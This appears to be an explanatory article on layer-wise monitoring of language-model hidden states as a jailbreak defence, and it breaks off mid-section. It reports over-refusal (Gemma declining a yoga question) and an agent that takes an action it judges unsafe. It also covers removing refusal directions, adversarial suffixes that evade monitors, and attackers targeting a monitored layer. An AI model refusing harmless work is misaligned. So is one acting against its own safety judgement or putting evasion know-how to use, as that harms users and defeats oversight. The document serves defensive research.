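# Monitoring a Language Model's Internal Representations Across Layers as a Safety Defence

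## How a language model builds up meaning, and what the proposal asks for

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It converts its input into long lists of numbers, revises them through a series of processing stages called layers, and predicts what comes next after the last layer. Monitoring a model's internal representations across layers is a proposed safety technique in which a second, much smaller program reads these lists at many layers and estimates whether they carry a harmful meaning. If they do, it raises an alarm, ideally before the model writes anything.

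Most safety filters check the text of the user's request, the model's answer, or both. The case for monitoring the model's internal representations instead is that the model builds up meaning gradually, and this is well under way before any text appears. Most of the published evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

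A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its first step, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues set out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), is to look up each token in a table of learned vectors. The word "bank" therefore starts from the same entry whether the sentence is about rivers or about loans. Each layer then computes two further vectors and adds both to the one already there:

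h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(l) is the hidden state of one token after layer l, and h(0) is the vector from the table.

Attention brings in context from earlier tokens. The model computes a "query" vector for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" vector for that token and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results and turns them into weights that add up to one. The attention output is the weighted sum of the values. A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel and combines their outputs. The feed-forward part processes only the current token's vector, using two matrix multiplications with a non-linear step in between. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the running vector as a shared channel that each of these components reads from and adds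 its result to.

The equation implies that a hidden state never contains information about later tokens in the text. It also implies that an early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, because layers add to the vector and do not replace it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more learned matrix and converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This completes one forward pass, which yields one new token. The program appends that token and runs the model again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers, Llama-3.2-3B has 28 and Qwen2.5-32B has 64. In Qwen2.5-32B, a 100-token prompt produces 6,400 hidden states before the model generates the first token of its answer. The model computes these states anyway, so a monitor can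 use them without a second run.

### "Bank" near "river"

The word "bank" has different meanings in "We walked along the river and sat on the bank" and "I had a cheque to pay in, so I went to the bank". From the first layer on, attention adds information from the earlier words to the vector for "bank", so the vectors in the two sentences increasingly differ. But in "The bank of the river was muddy", the hidden state for "bank" cannot contain anything about a river at any layer, because "river" comes later. Only the tokens from "river" onwards can combine the two. A monitor that reads a single token must therefore read one that comes after everything relevant, which is why many designs read the last token of the prompt.

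Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through three models in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. For each model, they used roughly 160 pairs of sentences for words with unrelated meanings and about 90 for words whose meanings have drifted apart, such as "mouse". At each layer they measured the cosine distance between the word's hidden states in the two sentences, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For unrelated meanings in Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones. In Llama-3.2-3B it rose less, from 0.48 to 0.55, and then returned to 0.48. The next-token predictions for the two sentences, however, kept diverging and differed most at the end.

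The two senses of a word look more alike again in the late layers, where the model treats them most differently. To test whether the late hidden states still mattered, Scott and his co-authors copied them from one sentence into the forward pass of the other. About 95 per cent of the ten most likely next tokens then matched the sentence that the copy came from, so the late states still carried the distinction, in a form that cosine distance picks up poorly. Some of the test sentences, including the one about the muddy river bank, put the clue after the ambiguous word, so part of the distance must come from other differences in wording. Word order alone does not explain the result. When the same word merely changed places in a reordered sentence, the middle-layer distance in Llama was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the ambiguous words.

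The model's prediction settles more steadily with depth than the word's sense does. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a translator for each layer of eight models to turn that layer's hidden state into a guess at the next token. The share of positions where the model's final choice was already the leading candidate rose from 20 to 35 per cent in the first fifth of the layers. It reached around 56 per cent over the middle stretch, which made up about 59 per cent of the depth. In the last fifth, the layers' additions to the hidden state grew up to ten times larger and put the leading token into the form that the output matrix needs. Larger models had a longer middle stretch but hardly any more layers at either end, which suggests that extra depth is used mostly for choosing among candidates. The evidence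 is correlational and covers two model families.

There is no such agreement on the depth at which word senses are clearest. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites tests on Llama-2 in which word meaning was clearest around layers 6 to 8 of 32. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that contrasts with the hump in Scott's curves. Simple classifiers, one per layer, were used to identify the sense of a word from the hidden states of Gemma-12B. Their accuracy dipped at middle depth, partly recovered, and never exceeded that of the early layers. The proposed explanation is that later hidden states shift towards the meaning of the whole passage and keep less about the individual word. The two results may also both be right, because the distance between two vectors and the ease of classifying them are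 different measurements. Nobody can name a layer at which meaning is finished in every model, so anyone who wants to read it has to measure where it is legible in each one.

### Refusal training, jailbreaks and monitors

Developers train their models to decline some requests. Liu, He and colleagues list the three usual methods in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers and further training makes highly rated ones more likely. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate model to rate them. All three change what the model tends to write, but the knowledge behind a dangerous answer may well remain.

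They also leave gaps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, report that human ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, and that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Later training can also undo the effect. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, applied DPO to three models and cut the average success rate of one known attack from 41 to 3 per cent. After the models were fine-tuned on harmless instructions, the rate rose to 44 per cent.

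The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt designed to bypass safeguards and make an AI system produce harmful content. Some jailbreaks make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form that refusal training hardly covered. According to Liu and his co-authors, many jailbreaks succeed even though the model's hidden states still carry a sign of harm.

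A monitor is a second line of defence. Text monitors, such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, classify the visible conversation and are usually language models themselves. A representation monitor works on hidden states, most often through a probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled examples. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability of harm. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the total measures how far along that direction the current hidden state lies. Liu and colleagues use a slightly larger probe with one intermediate layer. They note that a successful probe shows only that harmful and harmless prompts are separable in the hidden states, not that the model uses the same information when it writes.

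Only whoever runs a model can read its hidden states. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet receive only text, so the provider, or someone the provider gives access to, has to build any representation monitor for it. Anyone can build one for an open-weight model, which is why researchers outside the large companies work almost entirely on those models. A person who runs an open-weight model privately can also leave the monitor out.

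### TPR, FPR and AUROC

A monitor gives each input a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. If a test contains 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and the monitor flags 180 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.05. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it, so each rate is of little use without the other.

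AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every harmful input scores above every harmless one.

AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it can easily make them look better than they are. Guan and colleagues tested four probes and two text monitors on the same answers from Qwen2.5-32B. The text monitors reached AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996, and the probes reached between 0.965 and 0.982. The researchers also set a threshold for each monitor on one batch of answers, aiming for an FPR of 5 per cent, and applied it to another batch. The probe with the AUROC of 0.982 then flagged 19 per cent of the harmless answers, while the text monitors flagged about 6 per cent. However, the probes need far less computation,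 because they reuse numbers that the model has already computed.

A probe may also reach a high AUROC without relying much on meaning. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports AUROCs of about 0.9 for harmfulness probes on a model at the very start of training, when its parameters were still close to random. Such a model has learned almost nothing, so the probes were probably detecting a few words that tend to appear in harmful text.

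Pseudo-malicious prompts, which are harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, directly test for this fault. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes such prompts from a published test set, for example "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" A monitor that reacts to words will flag them, but it can still have a very low false positive rate on ordinary harmless requests. The rates for the two kinds of request should therefore be reported separately.

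### The proposal and its three designs

The proposal dates from December 2025, when Yona and colleagues reported in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that a word's meaning can change after the layer that appears to settle whether the model refuses. They called for "continuous semantic monitoring throughout the forward pass". The phrase doesn't specify how to build such a monitor. "Semantic" means that the monitor must read meaning, so a list of forbidden words does not qualify. "Throughout the forward pass" means that it must take readings at many depths. "Continuous" cannot be literal, because a model with 28 layers has only 28 points at which to take a reading after a layer. In practice, the readings must be close enough together that the monitor doesn't miss a change of meaning between them.

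A safety check at layer 12 of a 32-layer model has a weakness that programmers know from ordinary software. A program checks that a user may write to a certain file and a moment later writes to it. If someone swaps the file in between, the check was correct but the program still changes the wrong file. In the model, 20 more layers revise the vector after it has been checked. Unlike in the file example, nobody intervenes between layers, and every later hidden state follows from the same input and the same fixed parameters. All of these states are available before the first word of the answer goes out, so a monitor can repeat the check at as many layers as its operator is willing to spend compute on.

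Moving the single check to the last layer might not close the gap. According to Liu and colleagues, signs of harm often emerge in the intermediate layers and weaken in later ones, where following instructions and completing the task take over. Scott's ambiguous words also lay closer together near the last layer than in the middle layers. A single check can come before the meaning has formed or after its traces have faded, and the right layer in between varies from model to model.

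Published monitors handle this in different ways, and the word "trajectory" in a title doesn't reliably indicate which one a monitor uses. Suppose a readout gives each layer a score, from s(1) for the first layer to s(L) for the last.

A snapshot uses only one of these scores. Guan and her co-authors use snapshot probes that read layer 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B. This design takes little compute and is easy to calibrate. Zhang and colleagues object that the most informative layer varies between models and even between prompts for the same model, and that an attacker who knows which layer the monitor reads can concentrate on that layer.

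A layer profile combines the scores of many layers. Sentinel, the detector that Liu's group built, trains one probe per layer on the last token's hidden state, drops largely redundant layers, and combines the remaining scores into a single probability using a simple weighted sum. It has fewer than five million parameters and adds about 50 milliseconds. The group tested it on seven open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The paper uses the term "trajectories" throughout, but the finished detector receives a set of scores from a few chosen layers.

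The third design looks at how the profile changes across layers, whatever its overall level. Zhang's detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, comes closest to this. It keeps a fixed bank of reference prompts and records how highly the harmless ones rank among a new prompt's nearest neighbours at each layer. Ordinary requests stay near harmless prompts at every layer, while jailbreaks tend to start near malicious prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. An outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts flags unusual sequences of these rankings. On Llama2-7B, the method caught 95 per cent of jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent on ordinary requests and 2 per cent on pseudo-malicious ones.

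Suppose one input has harmfulness scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at four successive layers, and another has scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. A snapshot at the second layer rates the first input as more harmful, while a snapshot at the third layer rates the second as more harmful. A monitor that averages the profile gives both 0.45, and one that takes the maximum gives both 0.8. A monitor of the path distinguishes them because the first input's scores fall and the second's rise. But it could not distinguish the second input from a third that scored 0.2 lower at every layer (allowing negative scores), because their scores change in the same way.

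The distinction between profile and path is not sharp. A weighted sum over the profile measures a change if it gives the last layer a positive weight and the first a negative one. Zhang's outlier detector receives the whole sequence of ranks, which includes their level as well as their change with depth. Good results from such a detector do not by themselves prove that it relied on the change with depth, and researchers disagree about whether that change adds anything.

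Hidden states change from layer to layer and also from token to token as the model writes its answer. *ADTGuard* (2026) lists several recent monitors that track risk across layers or over the course of the answer. According to the paper, most of them fix in advance which internal signals to observe and do not adjust that choice as the answer is written.

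## Where harmful meaning and refusal appear inside a model

A monitor's designer has to decide what it should detect before choosing which layers it should read. When someone asks a model how to build a bomb, the hidden states may contain one signal that the request is harmful and another that the model is about to refuse. On ordinary prompts these signals nearly always occur together, because the model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. A probe trained on such prompts could be detecting either signal. The two no longer occur together in a successful jailbreak, where the request is harmful but the model answers it.

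A probe also cannot show what the model does with the information. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which compares safety behaviour across languages, uses one direction for two tests. It scores hidden states along the direction to test whether harmfulness is decodable, meaning that an outside program can read it, but even accurate scores establish only a correlation. It also adds the direction to the hidden states, or removes it, to test whether the direction affects refusal.

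### The refusal direction

Most of this research builds on a result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a single direction that largely controls refusal.

To compute it, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. A chat model wraps every instruction in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow it, such as a marker that opens the model's turn. For each layer l and each of these closing tokens i, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the harmful instructions, did the same for the harmless ones, and subtracted:

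r(l, i) = average of h(l, i) over harmful instructions − average of h(l, i) over harmless instructions

A model with 32 layers and five closing tokens yields 160 candidate directions. The researchers tested each candidate on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it left the model's predictions on those requests almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only a word that often opens a refusal, such as "I".

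To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1, which gives r̂, and subtracted the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

If hidden states had only two numbers, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), the dot product would be 7. Subtracting 7r̂ from h would leave (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. The researchers removed the direction this way at every layer and every token. To add the direction, they computed h′ = h + r at every token, but only in the layer that r came from.

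Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and write unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction causally influences refusal in these models.

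Arditi's group acknowledges that the direction they chose could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They dropped harmful instructions that a model was unlikely to refuse and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse, so harmfulness and refusal coincided in the data they used to choose the direction.

This direction is not the only thing that keeps these models safe. The group also edited the models' parameters so that no layer could write to the direction, which is equivalent to removing it during the forward pass. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80 per cent of 159 harmful requests. When the researchers restored the model's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, the share fell to 23 per cent, so the model evidently had another way to reach a safe answer.

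Later studies have weakened the claim of a single direction further:

- In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one refusal direction cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent, so about three in ten of the refusals remained.
- Wollschläger and colleagues, whose 2025 work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found whole families of directions that can each produce or suppress refusal.
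- *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or too vague. Each kind had its own direction, yet steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.
- The forum post *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized* describes a test on Llama-3.1-8B with a separate direction for each layer. Removing these directions everywhere except at layer 12 worked as well as removing them at all 32 layers.

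All four results come from interventions. They imply that a monitor can detect signs of refusal at many layers, and that a model may still refuse when it scores low along one refusal direction.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two properties by reading them at different tokens. They had noticed that models refused the same harmful requests much less often when the template's closing tokens were missing. They therefore compared the representations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, a few positions later. Attention can supply both tokens with information from the entire instruction.

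Zhao and colleagues located two clusters of hidden states at both the last instruction token and the last token of the prompt, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it answered. They then compared these clusters with cases in which harmfulness and refusal disagree. Harmful instructions that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster at the last instruction token, but closer to the harmless cluster at the last token of the prompt. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. This part of the evidence, which is correlational, shows that the hidden states grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt.

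The difference between the cluster centres at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction to the model's internal representation of a harmless prompt still makes the model refuse, so counting refusals does not distinguish the two directions.

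The researchers therefore devised a "reply inversion" test. They appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A harmful prompt should now draw the agreeable word and a harmless prompt the refusing one. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcomes with a cake and a bomb:

| Prompt | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
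|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | "No" | added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| How to make a bomb | "Certainly" | subtracted: "No" | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer to the question about harm in the expected way for both prompts. The bomb prompt is the more informative test of the refusal direction. If that direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have left the answer at "Certainly". The answer changed to "No" instead, which suggests that the direction makes refusal words more likely whatever the question is.

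For the same reason, the unchanged "No" for the cake is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers take it as a sign that the model still treats the cake as harmless, but the refusal direction favours "No" anyway. A commenter on the forum version, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, also questioned whether answering "No" to a question counts as refusing. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by directly eliciting words of refusal. The test still shows that the two directions have different effects.

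Later papers found the same separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions in more models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests very cleanly. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families and finds the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmfulness remained easier to separate than refusal in attacks spread over several conversation turns. These results are correlational, but they agree across models and laboratories.

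A monitor of refusal is therefore likely to miss the attacks it should catch. Arditi's group added an adversarial suffix to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. Such a suffix is a string of mostly meaningless tokens that an algorithm optimises to stop the model from refusing. The score along the refusal direction dropped to roughly the level of harmless requests, so a monitor that relied on it would have missed the attack. Random suffixes of the same length left the score high. The test covers only one suffix and one small model, but Zhao and colleagues also found a low refusal signal in several kinds of jailbreak, while the harmfulness signal often remained strong.

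Zhao's group used this to build Latent Guard, a monitor that uses the model's hidden state at the last instruction token to assign a prompt to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75 per cent of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for the text monitor Llama Guard 3. Persuasion was one of Latent Guard's best categories, and the two monitors' accuracy was closer across the other jailbreaks. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, which a monitor that tracks refusal would flag.

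Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A harmfulness probe trained mainly on requests about weapons might therefore work less well on fraud. The harmfulness signal also stays high for only some jailbreaks, so a monitor that relies on it will miss others.

### The recognition and execution axes

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how the relation between the two directions changes across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They called the directions the recognition axis and the execution axis. They first found the attention heads (parallel attention calculations within a layer) that contribute most to refusal, then ran every prompt twice, once normally and once with these heads switched off.

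The recognition axis comes from a probe trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts in the runs without the refusal heads. For the execution axis, the researchers subtracted each prompt's hidden state in that run from the one in its normal run, and trained a probe to separate the resulting differences for harmful and harmless prompts. Let N be the average harmful hidden state minus the average harmless one in normal runs, and let M be the same quantity with the refusal heads off. The axes then point approximately along

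recognition = M

execution = N − M

In early layers, the cosine similarity between the axes was about −0.9, so they pointed in almost opposite directions. In deep layers, it approached that of randomly chosen vectors. Wu and colleagues conclude that recognising harm and refusing it are closely linked at first but become independent in later layers, and that jailbreaks can exploit this separation.

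The cosine of −0.9 is hard to interpret because M enters the two formulas with opposite signs. Suppose switching off the refusal heads only made the difference between harmful and harmless prompts somewhat larger, so that N = 0.8M. The execution axis would then be −0.2M and the cosine exactly −1, even with no mechanism linking recognition to refusal. If N and M had the same length and were at right angles, the cosine would still be −0.71. The actual axes are probe weights and can deviate from this arithmetic, but the method may produce part of the early opposition. Repeating the calculation with an equal number of unrelated heads switched off would help show how large that part is.

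The near-zero value in deep layers is easier to accept, but it doesn't show that recognition has no effect on execution. Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in that space nearly always have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. A value in this range means that a score along one axis does not automatically include the score along the other. The model can still use the recognition score in one layer to change the execution score in the next. Zhao's two directions were also almost at right angles, yet adding the harmfulness direction still caused refusals.

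Wu's own interventions show a link between harmful interpretation and refusal in two of the three models. The researchers added the recognition axis while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a request to explain how to quieten an agitated person. This produced a harmful interpretation in 42 per cent of cases in Llama, 74 per cent in Mistral and 96 per cent in Qwen. Mistral and Qwen refused in more than nine out of ten of these cases. Llama refused in fewer than one in ten, and mostly wrote dark content with a warning. The title's phrase "knowing without acting" therefore describes Llama much better than the other two models.

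Subtracting the axes led to a similar split. On JailbreakBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, removing the recognition axis alone led Mistral to give harmful answers to 98 per cent of requests and Qwen to 94 per cent. Removing the execution axis led to 82 and 76 per cent. Llama gave harmful answers to only 24 per cent with the recognition axis removed, compared with 80 per cent with the execution axis removed. On a second set of requests, removing the execution axis drew more harmful answers from all three models. Refusal in Mistral and Qwen evidently depends at least partly on the recognition axis, which is supposed to be independent of it.

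The effect of the execution axis also varies widely between models. Adding it to harmless requests from one dataset raised the refusal rate from zero to 96 per cent in Llama, 42 per cent in Mistral and 18 per cent in Qwen. In another experiment, the researchers switched off the refusal heads and amplified the recognition axis up to twentyfold, and the model never refused. This shows that refusal needs those heads, but it provides little evidence about normal runs, in which the heads are on.

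The study supports scoring harmfulness and refusal separately when monitoring a model. It does not show how an individual prompt's harmfulness score changes with depth. The curve from −0.9 to zero compares two axes that the researchers refitted at each layer, using only 40 training samples. An attack could change the scores of the hidden states it produces without changing that curve.

### Safety layers

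If particular layers were responsible for recognising harmful requests, a monitor could concentrate on them. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, reported a small block of such layers in the middle of each of four models. They first compared the hidden states of random pairs of prompts. In the early layers, a normal and a malicious prompt were about as similar as two normal ones, but in the middle layers they were clearly less similar. This gap did not appear in the versions of the models without safety training, where those were available.

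The comparison is correlational, and *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) confirms it with the same kind of measurement. According to Baek's slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Yao's group also intervened by multiplying the parameters of a block of layers by a factor above 1 and counting refusals of pseudo-malicious questions, such as how to kill a computer process. They then extended the block one layer at a time. Refusals increased as long as the added layers mattered for safety and decreased once the block included layers that did not. Multiplying by a factor below 1 made the models less safe.

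Three of the four models also appear in Arditi's study, and the results fit together well. The table shows the layer from which Arditi's group took the refusal direction, together with two larger models that illustrate the range:

| Model | Number of layers | Layer of refusal direction | Safety layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 10 | 6–11 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 14 | 6–14 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 12 | 6–12 |
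| Llama-2 70B | 80 | 21 | not tested |
| Qwen 72B | 80 | 62 | not tested |

The studies may count layers slightly differently, but in each model they have in common, the refusal direction comes from the upper end of the safety layers. That would make sense if these layers detect harm and the result is then ready for use. The relative depth of the chosen layer differs between the large models. Llama-2 70B and Qwen 72B both have 80 layers, but the chosen layer is about a quarter of the way up in Llama-2 70B and more than three quarters of the way up in Qwen 72B. The Qwen layer is close to the latest one that Arditi's group allowed in the search, so an even later layer might have scored better.

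The safety layers are in doubt. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, could not reproduce them on the same four models. They also used ten different sets of harmful requests to test three methods that look for safety in smaller components, such as single parameters or neurons. If a method found a fixed safety mechanism, it should select the same components for every set. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap between all ten selections was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and in one model it was 0.01. *Surgery* (2026) summarises further disagreement about which layers matter most, with one method identifying the early layers in Llama-2 7B, the middle and final layers in Gemma-2 9B, and the last layer in Qwen2-7B.

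The most informative layers also vary between prompts for the same model. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) took the refusal direction for English and Belarusian from layer 30. At that layer, the direction for Bashkir, a language of Russia, was at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir signal peaked at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. A monitor that read only layer 30 could work well in English but miss much of the signal in Bashkir and Tajik. In a forum post on Llama-3.1-70B, Hoffend (2025) found that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts grew steadily through all 80 layers for plain requests but followed a different course for jailbreaks. Hoffend's finding is weak evidence because it rests on 300 prompts and one model.

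The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Cosine similarity compares whole hidden states, so it can miss a small but consistent difference that a probe would find. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), simple classifiers distinguished malicious from normal prompts even in the early layers, where Li and Yao's group saw no gap. Success in early layers may reflect little more than vocabulary, since probes also score highly on an almost untrained model.

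Scaling parameters, by contrast, shows which layers perform computation that affects refusal. The result of that computation can remain readable in every later layer, so a builder could not use even a reliable list of safety layers to decide where to stop reading.

### Harmful content behind a safe answer

Hidden states can also contain harmful content even when the model's answer is safe. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues showed this in *Who's asking?* (NeurIPS 2024) by converting the hidden states of earlier layers into text. Whether the model revealed this content depended strongly on what kind of person the user appeared to be. The researchers varied that impression by describing the user in the prompt and by steering the hidden states. Steering got past the safety training much more often than the descriptions did.

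The extraction shows that the content is available, but not that the model was about to write it. A monitor that reads earlier layers may therefore raise an alarm about a request that the model goes on to refuse. An operator looking for users with harmful aims would count that alarm as a correct detection, while one who only wants to block harmful answers would count it as a false positive.

The opposite case is more dangerous, and it occurs in agents, which are models that carry out actions such as sending messages or running programs. In *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), probes could still read information about safety from the hidden states when an agent chose its action. But changes to the hidden states that strongly altered the agent's stated judgement of whether an action was safe had a much smaller and less reliable effect on which action it preferred. An agent can therefore classify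 an action as unsafe and take it anyway. A monitor could catch this by reading the information about safety from the hidden states, even if the agent doesn't act on it.

Causal evidence matters more when an attacker tries to hide from the monitor. If a probe detects something the model doesn't need for its answer, such as a typical choice of words, the attacker can remove it and still get the answer they want. A signal the model needs to understand the request should be harder to suppress without spoiling the answer. Wu and colleagues offer this explanation for why removing the recognition axis was a poor attack on Llama, but they did not test it separately.

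An unsafe answer does not by itself show whether a monitor could have helped. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) examines harmful requests written in code, but withdrew its explanation of what happens inside the model because its probe was only correlational. The paper notes that an encoding might leave the model's representation of harm intact and disrupt only the step from there to refusal, or it might damage the representation itself. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, but a monitor can read the representation only if it is intact.

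## Scoring each layer and combining the scores

To detect harmful meaning in hidden states, a builder needs a rule that turns each of these vectors into a number. Most published monitors learn the rule from examples, and they follow nearly the same procedure:

1. Collect prompts that people or another model have labelled as safe or unsafe.
2. Run each prompt through the model once, without generating an answer.
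3. Save the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
4. For each layer, fit a readout that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones.
5. Combine the scores of several layers, or keep only the best layer.

The monitored model's parameters do not change, so this takes little computation. For Qwen2.5-72B, Liu and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to extract the hidden states and 11 minutes to train the classifiers. The saved states used 6.1 gigabytes.

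The labelled prompts need more care than the computation. A readout can pick up any difference between the safe and unsafe prompts, so if the unsafe ones are also longer, ruder or about other subjects, it may measure length, rudeness or subject instead. Choosing the layer requires a separate set of prompts, because one of 80 layers can score highest by luck.

### Five readouts

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. At some layer, the hidden states average μ_s = (1, 0) for safe prompts and μ_u = (0, 1) for unsafe prompts. A new prompt produces the hidden state h = (0.2, 0.9) at that layer.

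The simplest readout uses the difference of the class means as a direction, as Arditi's group did for refusal:

w = μ_u − μ_s, score = w · h

Here w is (−1, 1) and the score is −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7. The point halfway between the two means scores 0, so the new state lies on the unsafe side.

A second readout compares the distances to the two class means, also known as centroids:

score = ‖h − μ_u‖ − ‖h − μ_s‖

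The state is 0.224 from the unsafe mean and 1.204 from the safe mean. The score is therefore 0.224 − 1.204 = −0.98, and the negative sign means that the state is closer to the unsafe mean. With ordinary distances, this readout always puts a state on the same side as the first readout does. The difference between the squared distances, 1.45 − 0.05 = 1.4, is exactly twice the 0.7 above.

Neither readout takes into account how much the hidden states vary within each class. The Mahalanobis distance does:

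d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each number varies within a class and which numbers vary together. Suppose the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.2. By ordinary distance, the state (0.8, 0.6) is 0.63 from the safe mean and 0.89 from the unsafe mean, so it is classified as safe. By Mahalanobis distance, it is 3.01 from the safe mean and 2.15 from the unsafe mean, so it is classified as unsafe. The classification changes because the second number varies little within a class, so a deviation in it adds much more to the Mahalanobis distance.

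Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) builds the same idea into a direction. It looks for the w that separates the class means as widely as possible relative to the spread within the classes. For two classes the solution is

w ∝ S_W⁻¹ (μ_u − μ_s)

where S_W measures the spread within the classes. In the example, w is proportional to (−1, 25), so the score depends almost entirely on the second number. If both classes share one covariance matrix, LDA with its threshold at the midpoint draws the same boundary as the Mahalanobis distance. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers has a covariance matrix with 8.4 million distinct entries. A few thousand prompts cannot determine that many, so builders have to stabilise the estimate, for example by adding a small constant to the diagonal.

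A nearest-neighbour readout keeps the labelled hidden states themselves and looks up the k closest ones:

score = (number of unsafe states among the k nearest) / k

If four of the five nearest states are unsafe, the score is 0.8. This nearest-neighbour score can follow a curved boundary, but the monitor has to store the examples and search them for every prompt. Zhang's Manifold Trajectory Kinetics uses a similar score, based on the ranks of harmless neighbours instead of a count of unsafe ones.

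Logistic regression, the simplest kind of probe, learns its direction by trial and correction:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

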